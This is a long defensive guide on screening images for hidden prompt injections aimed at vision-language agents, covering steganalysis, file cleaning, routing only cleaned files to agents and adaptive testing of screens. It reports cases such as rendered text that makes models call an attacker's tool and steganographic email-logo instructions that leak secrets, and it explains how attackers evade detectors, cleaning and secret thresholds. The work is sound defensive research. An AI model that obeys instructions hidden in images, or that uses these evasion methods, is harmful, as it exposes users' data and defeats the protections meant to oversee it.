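A detector's mistakes on one person's photographs are often related, because the photographs tend to come from the same phone. The project report *Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevný and Ker, 2014) compares users with one another instead of counting flags. It measures how much each user's pictures differ from everyone else's, then ranks users by how far they stand apart from those most similar to them. This requires no examples of the hiding method, but an unusual camera can also make an innocent user stand out, so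 the ranking is a good way to decide whose files to examine first but poor grounds for closing an account.

This does little against someone who plants a single picture on a web page for an agent to find, because the defender has to judge that file in isolation.

### What to do with a flag

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be true and how much harm a mistake would do. In the opening example, blocking every flagged file would stop about 1,100 innocent uploads for each payload blocked. That is worthwhile only if one payload does more than 1,100 times as much harm as one wrongly blocked file.

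Cleaning a flagged image by re-encoding it takes little compute and usually leaves an innocent user with a usable file, so it is a good response to statistical flags, most of which are false. The agent's tools should not have access to the original.

If the screen finds text that a person could easily have missed, the application can show it to the user and ask whether the model should take it into account. This is much easier for a user to answer than a question about a suspicious statistical score. People who are asked too often start to click through without reading, so it is best to ask only about readable text and consequential actions, such as sending an email after the agent has read a flagged file.

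The service should record the scores of all files, including those that pass, because the defender needs them to recalibrate and to spot repeated attempts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system pointless, and it analyses policies that wait before responding. Waiting is reasonable for a suspicious account, but not for a file that an agent is about to open.

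Blocking needs evidence that is rarely wrong, such as an exact match with a known attack file, a file type the service doesn't accept, or extracted text that tells an agent to send out passwords. Even then, a security researcher may have uploaded the file to study it, so the service should allow appeals.

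## Cleaning the input instead of judging it

No detector reliably finds a short message hidden in a large photograph, so a service can rebuild every file in a way designed to remove any payload. Security companies call this content disarm and reconstruction. It raises no false alarms, but it alters harmless files too, and it does little against readable text or payloads built to withstand processing.

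### Rewriting the container

The gentlest step is to decode the picture and write only its pixels to a new file, which omits any leftover data, comments, private chunks and second file format. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a tool that does this with Pillow, a common Python image library. In a test, ImSan disarmed all 392 polyglot images (files valid in more than one format), which the researchers confirmed by inspecting the rebuilt files by hand. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%.

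A program can even skip decoding a JPEG. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) notes that software can cut metadata out of a JPEG without recompressing the picture, so a radiologist loses no detail. But this also leaves the stored coefficients unchanged, along with any message in them. Rewriting a PNG likewise preserves every pixel value, so LSB messages, optimised perturbations and faint text all survive.

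The order of the colours in a picture's palette can carry a payload. A palette of 256 colours has enough possible orders to encode 1,684 bits, or 210 bytes, without changing how the picture looks. Converting the picture to ordinary RGB values discards the order.

Removing metadata also discards useful information. Many phones record a photograph's orientation as a tag, so the program has to rotate the pixels before deleting it. Dates and captions are lost, along with signed records of a picture's origin under C2PA, an industry standard. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports that social media sites routinely strip these records, and describes a way to recover them through an identifier in an invisible watermark. Any cleaning gentle enough to preserve that watermark would also preserve an equally robust hidden payload. A service that needs the record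 should therefore verify it before cleaning and store the result separately.

### Clearing the lowest bits

Setting the last bit of every colour value to 0 removes messages hidden by either LSB replacement or LSB matching. No value changes by more than one level, so even users who need fine detail rarely lose anything. Replacing the last bits with random bits also destroys the message, but it makes files of plain drawings much larger, and the chi-square and RS tests would then detect a full-length message in every cleaned picture.

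A message in the second-lowest bit survives either treatment. Morley reports in *Steganography* that overwriting the lowest bits failed in every test where the hiding method avoided them. Morley's employer sells file-rebuilding software, and the tests used only 42 images, but the result is expected because overwriting the lowest bits leaves the others unchanged.

#### Why the program must treat every value

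Suppose the program randomises the last bits but leaves a share u of the values untouched, and the recipient doesn't know which ones. A bit in an untouched value is always right, and a randomised bit is right half the time. The recipient therefore reads a hidden bit correctly with probability

u + (1 − u)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5u

At u = 0.1 this is 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, but a sender can compensate by storing each bit many times and having the recipient take a majority vote. A 1000 × 1000 RGB image has three million values, enough for about 2,640 copies of each bit of a 142-byte instruction. On average, 1,452 copies of each bit would be right and 1,188 wrong. Chance would almost never reverse a gap that large, so the recipient would nearly always recover the whole instruction.

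Information theory gives the upper limit. If the recipient reads each bit correctly with probability p, each value can carry at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of message. At p = 0.55 this is 0.0072 bits, or about 2.7 kB over the whole image.

When the program leaves a small fraction u of the values untouched, the limit on hidden data is roughly 0.72u² bits per value. Leaving 1% of the values untouched instead of 10% cuts that limit a hundredfold, to about 27 bytes. If the recipient knows which values the program skips, each of them can carry a full bit, and a tenth of the image can hide 37,500 bytes. A program that ignores one colour channel or a strip along the edge allows this, because anyone who can download a cleaned test image can discover which values it skips.

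### Reducing colour depth

Keeping only the top five bits of each value leaves 32 levels per colour instead of 256. This destroys anything hidden in the lowest three bits, but a sender can still use the fourth-lowest bit, especially in foliage or other busy areas where a change of eight levels is hard to see. Dropping the bits also causes visible bands in clear skies and loss of shading in medical scans.

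Setting the lowest three bits of each pixel value to 0 can erase faint text or increase its contrast, depending on the values of the text and background. Text of value 250 on a background of 255 disappears, because both become 248. Text of value 245 on a background of 250 becomes 240 on 248, so its contrast grows from five levels to eight. Likewise, some of the changes in a small perturbation vanish and others grow.

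### Resizing and recompressing

Resizing and JPEG compression damage far more than the lowest bits. Sun and colleagues tested them on messages hidden by neural networks. Three of their text-hiding methods recovered 74%, 89% and 92% of instructions exactly from unaltered pictures, but none after the researchers shrank the pictures to 75% of their size and enlarged them again.

JPEG compression also reduced exact recovery to zero. The paper gives the quality setting as 95 in one place and 75 in another, so this result doesn't show how mild the compression can be and still work. In a separate test at quality 100, storing the colour information at lower resolution was enough to have the same effect.

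Part of a message can survive even when the recovered text isn't an exact match. After resizing, the recipient's network for CLPSTNet, one of the three methods, still recovered about 85% of the bits correctly, compared with roughly 75% from guessing the most common value for each bit of English text. A sender might therefore get a shorter message through by repeating it.

Cleaning had mixed results against pictures hidden inside other pictures. Resizing reduced the quality of pictures recovered with DeepMIH from 47 decibels to 10, which leaves almost nothing recognisable. CRoSS generates a new picture instead of making small changes to an existing one. Its recovered pictures were poor even before cleaning, at 19 decibels, but cleaning lowered their quality by less than half a decibel.

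JPEG compression also weakens optimised perturbations without reliably stopping them. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tested compressed attack pictures on five open models. The attack still succeeded 4% to 8% of the time on everyday photographs and 12% to 36% of the time on photographs containing text.

Both operations degrade small print. Halving a scan's width and height shrinks letters from 12 pixels high to 6, and strong JPEG compression blurs the edges of characters. A service that handles contracts or medical scans may prefer to keep the full size and compress lightly. A service that shrinks pictures should use area scaling so that the resizing doesn't reveal a hidden image.

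#### What social networks do to payloads

Many services already recompress uploads for their own reasons. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH pictures to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them and tried to extract the payloads. The payloads were still readable after X and Instagram, which applied no further compression, but Facebook's compression prevented recovery every time.

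The test was small, with ten pictures per platform and a single hiding method. All ten payloads failed on Facebook, but the survival rate there could be as high as about a quarter. The test does show that a defender can't assume a picture from a social network has already been cleaned.

An attacker can also adapt to a known cleaning process. By comparing uploaded and downloaded files, Sun and colleagues estimated Facebook's JPEG quality at about 90 and worked out how it stored colour. They then retrained DeepMIH with a simulation of that compression. The quality of the recovered pictures rose from 9.78 to 20.85 decibels. That is far below the 47 decibels without compression, but probably enough to make out the subject.

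They advise platforms to vary the compression at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to simulate. They didn't test this, and an attacker could train on a range of settings too. Even the weakest setting in the range also has to be strong enough to destroy the payload. If one setting in ten lets a payload through, an attacker who posts 20 copies has an 88% chance that at least one survives.

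### Filtering and redrawing

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the middle value. Median filters preserve sharp edges better, but both can remove thin lines and fine print.

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) compared several cleaning methods on 64 small pictures made with Pulsar. Pulsar hides data in the random choices of a diffusion model, which draws a picture by removing noise step by step. An extraction counted as failed only if more than 48% of the bits were wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

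| Cleaning method | Extractions that failed | Bits wrong | Similarity to original (decibels) | Milliseconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 29% | identical | 0.3 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89% | 48.5% | 43.4 | 1.8 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 37.5 | 1.7 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 59% | 48.2% | 36.3 | 2.0 |
| Light blur | 13% | 47.1% | 38.4 | 2.1 |
| Heavy blur | 100% | 49.0% | 30.4 | 2.1 |
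| One diffusion step | 8% | 47.0% | 50.5 | 27.7 |
| Diffusion step with computed disruption | 98% | 48.6% | 46.3 | 82.9 |

Distorting a picture more doesn't necessarily clean it better. The light blur changed the pictures more than JPEG at quality 90, but stopped far fewer extractions. By the untouched-share formula, getting 48.5% of the bits wrong is equivalent to leaving 3% of the values untouched. In pictures this small, that is room for only about five bytes of hidden data.

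The last row is Frants and Agaian's own method, which adds a little noise, computes the small change that would most disrupt a diffusion model, and then removes the noise in one step. It preserves the picture better than JPEG compression does, but would take about 2.3 hours to clean 100,000 pictures, compared with three minutes for JPEG. The researchers measured picture quality, but not whether a vision model still understands the cleaned picture. That matters because the method is itself a kind of optimised perturbation. Pulsar's decoder also got 29% of the bits wrong even without cleaning, so the test started from a weak payload.

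Other researchers redraw the whole picture. *SUDS* (2023) uses a neural network that reduces a picture to a compact description and rebuilds it, which removes both classical and neural payloads without detecting them first. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a diffusion model for the same purpose and describes traditional cleaning as ineffective against neural hiding. Sun and colleagues' results suggest this claim is too broad, since simple resizing stopped exact recovery with every text method they tried. For payloads that resist, *Erase and Repair* (2023) erases the hidden picture and then repairs the damage to the visible one. This worked even on hiding methods trained to withstand attacks.

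Redrawing an image with a generative model can introduce errors that are harder to spot than blur. For example, the model may replace an unclear 3 with a crisp 8. This makes redrawing a poor choice for invoices, scans and evidence.

### Readable text survives

Any cleaning that keeps a picture useful also keeps text that the model can read. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested how much protection cleaning gives. They added one line of text to the top of images such as documents, and refined the wording until it made a model call a tool of the attacker's choice when the user asked an ordinary question about the image. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with no defence, after two kinds of cleaning, and when the researchers also gave the model an OCR transcript placed between warnings not to follow it.

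| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR transcript with warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Chen and colleagues refined the wording on models without these defences, so an attacker who prepared for cleaning would probably do better. The low figure for GPT-5.5 after halving may come from its difficulty reading small type, since the attack also rarely worked on it when the letters were only 8 pixels high. Halving would make legitimate small print harder to read too. Cleaning therefore has to be combined with OCR and limits on the model's tools.

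### Giving agents only the cleaned file

Cleaning protects an agent only if the agent and all its tools open the cleaned copy. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the logo of an email signature, using the lowest bits of the pixel values, frequency coefficients or a PNG text field. The instructions have no effect until a tool decodes the logo and passes the text to the agents that act on the email.

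In one test, agents had a tool for decoding text hidden in images and ran it on a logo in an email. All 24 payloads led to a leak of secrets, and a keyword filter on the decoded text stopped only nine. The test shows what can happen after decoding, but it did not measure how often an ordinary agent would decode a logo. Cleaning the picture for the vision encoder would not have changed the result if the mail program had left the original where the decoding tool could open it.

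Yocam and colleagues, who didn't test any products, warn that file-rebuilding products usually process attachments but not pictures embedded in a message, and don't reliably remove metadata or payloads in frequency coefficients. ImSan's results show that a program can easily remove metadata by writing only the pixels, but the warning about embedded pictures is a good reason to check every route by which a file can arrive.

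Their own defence labels everything a decoding tool returns as untrusted and blocks sensitive actions that depend on it. This stopped all 24 attacks, but it works only if the developer has registered every tool that can decode hidden data. An agent that writes its own program to read the lowest bits would get around it, unless the developer treats the code tool as a decoder too. Such a program would find nothing in the lowest bits of a cleaned file.

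The developer should clean each file before saving it anywhere the agent can reach. The download tool should also clean files, because an agent that knows a picture's web address can fetch the original again. If a user wants a photograph cropped at full quality, the agent can work out the crop on the cleaned copy, and a separate program can apply it to the original. Some tasks, such as forensic analysis, need the exact original bytes. An agent doing that work should run without network access, private data or tools that can change anything outside its workspace.

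## Testing a screen against an attacker who knows it

A screen that catches every known attack can still fail against someone who studies it first. How badly it fails depends mostly on whether the payload needs the property the screen measures. A hidden instruction has to be readable to the model, so a check that reads text is hard to avoid completely. But the instruction doesn't need any particular byte entropy or pixel statistics, so an attacker can change those freely.

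### How to run the test

The tester first writes down what the attacker knows and can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have a model's weights, attackers who see only the scores it gives to possible outputs, and attackers who see only its final answer. For a screen, the tester should add whether the attacker knows the checks and thresholds, how many files they can upload, and whether the service tells them when it rejects one. It is safest to assume the attacker knows everything except secrets the service can easily replace, such as a random key.

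Nasr and colleagues also give their attackers ample computing power, because they are testing whether a defence works, not how long it holds out. Their attacks got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The attack should target the whole chain, from the file check to the limits on the agent's tools, because the pass rates for separate checks don't determine the pass rate for the chain. If half of the attack files pass each of two checks, anywhere from none to half of them may pass both. Evading one check can also make another harder to pass. For example, scattering a message over the lowest bits defeats trial extraction, but the attacker then has to get the seed needed to reassemble the message past the text filter.

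An attack succeeds only if the file passes the screen and the payload still works afterwards. An instruction works if the model follows it, and a hidden message works if the recipient can read it. Suppose 60 of 100 files pass and the payload works in 50 of the 100, but only 15 files pass with a working payload. The attack's success rate is 15%.

The defender has to set the false-positive rate before the attack starts and keep the thresholds fixed. Otherwise, the defender could catch more attacks just by flagging more innocent files. Azov and colleagues followed this rule with SALLIE and allowed at most 0.1% false positives on their validation data, but one version then flagged 0.5% of the innocent texts in the final test. The tester should therefore measure the rate again on new files from the service.

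The report should state the attacker's total uploads, flagged uploads, processor time and hours of human work, and how much capacity or legibility the payload lost. A screen that an attacker gets past after ten uploads is much weaker than one that takes a million.

### Common errors

Testers can follow these steps and still use an attack that is too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Nearly all the original papers had included an attack designed for the defence, but the researchers got past all thirteen defences, including temporal dependency, the audio check that compares a partial transcript with the full one.

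They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. They found several recurring errors:

- Many researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it for the new one.
- Some attacks left out a processing step, or spread their effort over many components when one or two decided the outcome.
- Some attacks pursued a goal that didn't match success. For example, an attack might minimise the sum of a detector's score and a measure of how far the payload is from working. If the first falls from 8 to 1 and the second rises from 2 to 3, the sum improves while the payload gets worse.
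- Some researchers tried only one way of searching for an attack. When a defence makes it hard to calculate useful changes from the model's weights, a search that looks only at the outputs may still succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy beat all thirteen defences, and they conclude that testing against an attacker who knows the defence can't be automated. A good result on a standard set of attacks is therefore only a first step. Nasr and colleagues also recruited human attackers through an online contest with more than 500 participants.

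These studies tested image classifiers and language models. No such test of a complete media screen appears to have been published.

### Hiding trained against a known detector

Steganalysis has the most detailed record of attackers and defenders responding to each other. A sender with a copy of a neural detector can calculate whether raising or lowering each value in an image would make the detector less likely to flag it, and favour that direction when hiding the message. Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, did this with JPEG coefficients, adjusting only as many as needed to fool the detector.

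At 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, the detector missed 18.7% of ordinary stego pictures and 99.6% of the new ones. It flagged 17.5% of clean pictures in both cases.

The researchers then retrained the detector on the new pictures. It missed 24.2% of them and flagged 27.4% of clean pictures. Its total error, the average of those two rates, was 25.8%. A detector trained and tested on ordinary hiding had a total error of 18.7%, and random guessing would give 50%.

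They repeated this for five rounds. In every round, the sender's new pictures got past the latest detector at least 97% of the time, and retraining brought the total error back to between 23% and 26%. Whichever side moved last had the advantage, and in daily use that is usually the attacker, because the screen stays the same while attackers study it.

*Backpack* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2022) gives the sender a stronger method. It builds on *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, in which the sender privately makes pictures, trains a new detector on them and then makes pictures that evade it. With Backpack, the sender tries to fool all the detectors trained so far, whereas the older method fooled only the latest.

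The table gives the total error of detectors trained on matching examples, so it shows how well a defender does after retraining. Both studies hid 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient in JPEGs. GFR and DCTR are hand-designed sets of noise measurements. The sender didn't target GFR, DCTR or SRNet.

| Detector | Tang and colleagues, ordinary hiding | Tang and colleagues, hiding aimed at a detector | Bernard and colleagues, ordinary hiding | Bernard and colleagues, hiding aimed at a detector |
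|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network that the sender targeted | 18.7% | 25.8% | 7.5% | 47.6% |
| GFR | 30.4% | 34.2% | 10.0% | 31.5% |
| DCTR | 36.3% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| SRNet | not tested | not tested | 6.0% | 15.6% |

After seven rounds of Backpack, retraining the targeted network hardly helped, and its error rate was close to that of random guessing. SRNet, which was not the target, did much better, so a defender using a network the sender didn't anticipate can still detect some hidden content.

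*Natias* (2024) found a similar pattern with newer detectors and messages hidden in pixels. Detectors the sender targeted were right only 35% to 49% of the time. One of them, CovNet, recovered to between 66% and 81% after retraining. Detectors the sender hadn't targeted were right 51% to 82% of the time, depending on message length and method.

This takes the sender more computing time and leaves less flexibility. When Backpack targeted three kinds of network at once, it needed about 16 minutes per picture on a high-end graphics processor by the third round. Pictures optimised for one message length did worse than ordinary hiding methods at shorter lengths, and the results didn't carry over to pictures from another source.

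The compatibility test for JPEGs saved at the highest quality also limited how much the sender could hide. A detector based on it made almost no errors at 0.1 bits per coefficient, so Bernard and colleagues cut the message to a tenth of that. At that length, Backpack raised the detector's error from 6.0% to 36.4%. In their 512 × 512 greyscale pictures, the shorter message is at most about 320 bytes, which may still be enough for a 142-byte instruction.

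The numbers from these experiments are hard to apply to a real service for two reasons. First, the researchers mostly simulated the changes that an ideal code would make instead of hiding and recovering real messages. Practical codes come close to the ideal, but a strict test would recover the hidden messages. Second, a detector that flags 17.5% of clean pictures is useless for screening even without an attack. At the very low false-positive rates that a service requires, a sender would need much less help to evade the detector.

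Attackers also need less expertise than before. Wu and Wang had GPT-4o, now an old model, improve three published hiding methods. The error rate of the detector SRNet rose by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, for example from 10.5% to 13.9%, even though it was retrained each time. These gains are small, but GPT-4o wrote the new rules itself.

Retraining is easy for a defender who has examples. *StegGNN* reports that about 100 pairs of cover and stego pictures were enough to retrain SRNet to detect its method with more than 95% accuracy. A defender who can obtain the attacker's program can make those pairs in minutes. But a defender who has only found one planted picture on a web page has a single example and no matching cover.

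### Comparing the screens

The table describes an attacker who knows each check. "Reasoning" means that no adaptive test appears to have been published.

| Screen | What it measures | Can an attacker change this and keep the payload? | Cost to the attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure checks | File layout and bytes outside the picture | Only by moving the payload into the picture or an expected text field | Loses almost unlimited space | Reasoning |
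| Byte entropy | How evenly byte values occur | Yes, by re-encoding | About a third more bytes with Base64 | Measured on encrypted files, not on media |
| Edge density | Share of sharp changes in brightness | Yes, with fainter text | Fewer successes as contrast falls | Contrast measured, screen itself not tested |
| OCR | Words that the software can read | Often, by distorting or splitting the text | Some legibility, amount unknown | Company demonstration without success rates |
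| Pair tests | Balance between paired values | Yes, by changing values in both directions | None with LSB matching | Measured |
| Trained steganalysis | Learned patterns in noise | Yes, with a copy of the detector | Minutes of processor time per picture, sometimes capacity | Measured, with retraining |
| Perturbation detectors | How the model reacts to the input | Usually | Slightly larger changes to pictures, much louder noise in the best audio case | Measured, mostly on classifiers and speech recognisers |
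| Query matching | Similarity between uploads | Yes | More uploads, or none if the attacker works on other models | Measured on classifiers |
| Cleaning | Nothing, but it destroys fragile payloads | Readable text survives, and some hiding methods can adapt | Capacity or quality of the hidden content | Measured for a few methods |

Pair tests are the weakest against an informed attacker, who can evade them just by switching from LSB replacement to LSB matching or by preparing the cover as Powell did.

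An attacker can change byte entropy almost as easily, for example with Base64, which writes every three bytes as four characters. Entropy is still useful for sorting unknown blocks, but detection depends mostly on the structure check that finds them.

An attacker who makes text fainter to evade an edge-density filter also makes the attack less effective, at least on a plain background. In Zhu's experiment, the faintest text worked about half as often as the strongest. Nobody appears to have tested the attack against the filter, which would also have more trouble detecting text in busy photographs.

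OCR measures something the payload needs, but a general OCR program reads text differently from a vision model. InkJect exploited that gap with slanted text. Using the protected model as the reader narrows the gap, because if the reader can't make out the text, the model probably can't either. Some gap remains because the two may receive different prompts or image sizes. An attacker could also aim a payload at the reader, so this setup needs an adaptive test more than any other check in the table.

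Trial extraction is strong for the same reason, since evading it adds a second thing for the attacker to deliver.

Perturbation detectors measure a side effect of the perturbation, so they are often easy to evade, as Carlini and Wagner's attack showed. Rebuilding sound from a mel spectrogram was harder to defeat, but nobody appears to have shown that it protects current audio models.

Cleaning and structure checks force the attacker to choose another kind of payload. Rewriting an image's pixels removes any data added after the end of the file, even if the attacker knows about the cleaning. Whether a payload in the pixels will survive is harder to predict, as Sun and colleagues found when they retrained a hiding method to survive Facebook's compression.

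### Secret thresholds, random checks and upload limits

Keeping a threshold secret adds little protection if the attacker can calculate the score and see which files pass. Each upload can halve the range in which the threshold must lie, so ten uploads locate it to within a thousandth of the range. The attacker may not even need to find it. Bernard and colleagues kept adjusting a picture until the detector scored it lower than the untouched original, so it would pass at any threshold that let the original through.

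The SRNet results suggest that keeping the detector itself secret helps more, but this protection is only partial. Natias targets features that several detectors share, and it lowered the accuracy of detectors it had not targeted by up to 3.9 percentage points more than an earlier method did. A defender who uses a well-known public detector unchanged doesn't get the protection of secrecy.

When hiding data this way, senders can also keep some settings secret, such as the share of values they adjust to fool the detector. A defender who knows the share can train on matching examples, so *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) treats the choice of share as a game between the two sides.

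Random checks, such as a different crop or blur for each upload, prevent an attacker from preparing for one exact alteration, but not for the whole range. Tramèr and colleagues list averaging over a defence's random choices as a standard attack technique. Retrying also works, as it does against random compression settings, so randomness is most useful when the service also counts failed attempts.

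Limits on uploads work against attackers who have to learn from the service's answers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting an attacker's search across uploads instead of judging each picture alone, and also described a way to disguise that search. A stricter similarity threshold catches more searches but also flags more innocent near-copies, a trade-off that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), defenders can measure that trade-off reliably only against an attacker who adapts. Feng and colleagues' attack on Blacklight showed why.

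Attackers care more about flagged uploads than unflagged ones, because flags can get an account closed. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that ordinary attacks of this kind get about half of their uploads flagged. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) presents attacks that cut the number of flagged uploads by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 uploads and a service closes an account after ten flags. If half the uploads are flagged, the attacker needs 500 accounts. Cutting the flags by a factor of 7.3 reduces that to about 70.

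*Rewriting the Budget* says that stealthy attacks may make millions of unflagged uploads for every hundred flagged ones. At a limit of 1,000 uploads a day per account, a million uploads would take 1,000 accounts a full day. A service therefore needs a limit on all uploads as well as on flagged ones. Neither limit affects an attacker who prepares a picture entirely on other models and plants it once.

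### Are simple screens worth running?

One view is that a simple screen is worthless once attackers know about it. The pair tests support this, since avoiding them takes no skill or capacity. Once someone builds an evasion method into a free toolkit, even people who have never heard of the screen can get past it.

Many attackers make no effort to disguise their text. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of web pages with prompt injections by searching for standard phrases. This doesn't establish the opposing view that most attackers never study the screen, because a search that could find only careless attacks can't measure what share of all attacks are careless.

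The value of a screen depends heavily on the share of attacks that are careless. Suppose a screen catches 90% of careless attacks and 10% of careful ones. It catches 66% of all attacks if 70% are careless, but only 26% if 20% are careless.

Sixteen minutes of processor time per picture adds up to about three years on one processor for someone who wants to send 100,000 pictures. That is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't hinder someone who plants a single picture for an agent to find. Simple screens therefore protect better against bulk abuse than against a targeted attack.

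The second view is stronger for checks that raise few false alarms and measure something the payload needs, such as structure checks, trial extraction and reading the text. It is weaker for pair tests and generic noise detectors, which add false alarms and stop only attackers using old tools. In either case, the defender shouldn't give an agent more freedom because a file has passed. If a developer removes an approval step because of a screen, an attacker who gets past the screen can do more harm than with no screen at all.
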